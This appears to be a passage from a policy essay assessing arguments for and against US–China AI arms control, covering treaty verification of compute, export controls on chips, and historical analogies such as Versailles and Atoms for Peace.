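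They give two reasons why Beijing would nevertheless welcome AI arms control. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party could secretly excuse Chinese companies from it. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They also think verification is close to impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and switching between them leaves nothing for an inspector to count. Their historical examples are Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet cheating on nuclear agreements, and Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

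Dodge and Hochberg instead argue that the United States and its allies should develop their own AI as fast as possible and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the things AI depends on, including chips, chipmaking machines, software and trained people.

The record of the past three years does not fit their account of Chinese motives very well. If China wanted to trap its rival in rules, it would presumably have endorsed the REAIM documents of 2024 and 2026, and Xinhua would have had reason to publicise what Bessent described. China does favour broad international bodies it can help shape, such as the AI organisation it proposed in 2025, and its proposed ban on autonomous weapons is too narrow to restrict anyone much. But if Lee is right that fear of American cyber tools led Beijing to the May talks, then Beijing has a reason to want some agreements besides the chance to cheat on them.

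Their point about the two legal systems is harder to answer. A limit on training would bind Google and OpenAI in practice, but outsiders would struggle to learn whether a Chinese laboratory had received a secret exemption. Egel and Vaynman reply that arms control has never depended on trust, but this helps only where a state can detect cheating in time. That may be possible for very large data centres, but not for software in drones, where Dodge and Hochberg are right that there is little to inspect.

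They overstate the case when they add that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Their own policy would control physical chips, access to them over the internet, and chips already in circulation. To enforce it, American officials would have to know where the chips are and who is using them, which is most of what an inspector would need to know to check a limit on training. They admit that the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tenders found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken a treaty, but they also weaken export controls, which China has no reason to help enforce.

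The historical examples also support narrower conclusions than the ones drawn from them. The other powers knew about Germany's violations and chose not to respond, so better verification would not have saved the Versailles limits. This is a good argument for deciding in advance how to respond to a breach. Atoms for Peace spread nuclear technology because that was its purpose, whereas a limit on AI training need not involve sharing models or chips.

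Kritski and Almeida (2026) take nearly the opposite view of the politics in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. They argue that AI has no finish line, that calling it a race adds to the danger, and that rivals have reached agreements before when they were frightened enough. One of their examples is the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a weak example because the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme as it signed. Fear can lead governments to sign an agreement, but they still need a way to check whether the others are complying.

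A policy of denial also works only for a limited time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they expect ten only if enforcement becomes much stricter. If China then makes enough good chips of its own, the United States will no longer be able to deny it chips or to count them the easiest way, by tracing them from a handful of factories in friendly countries.
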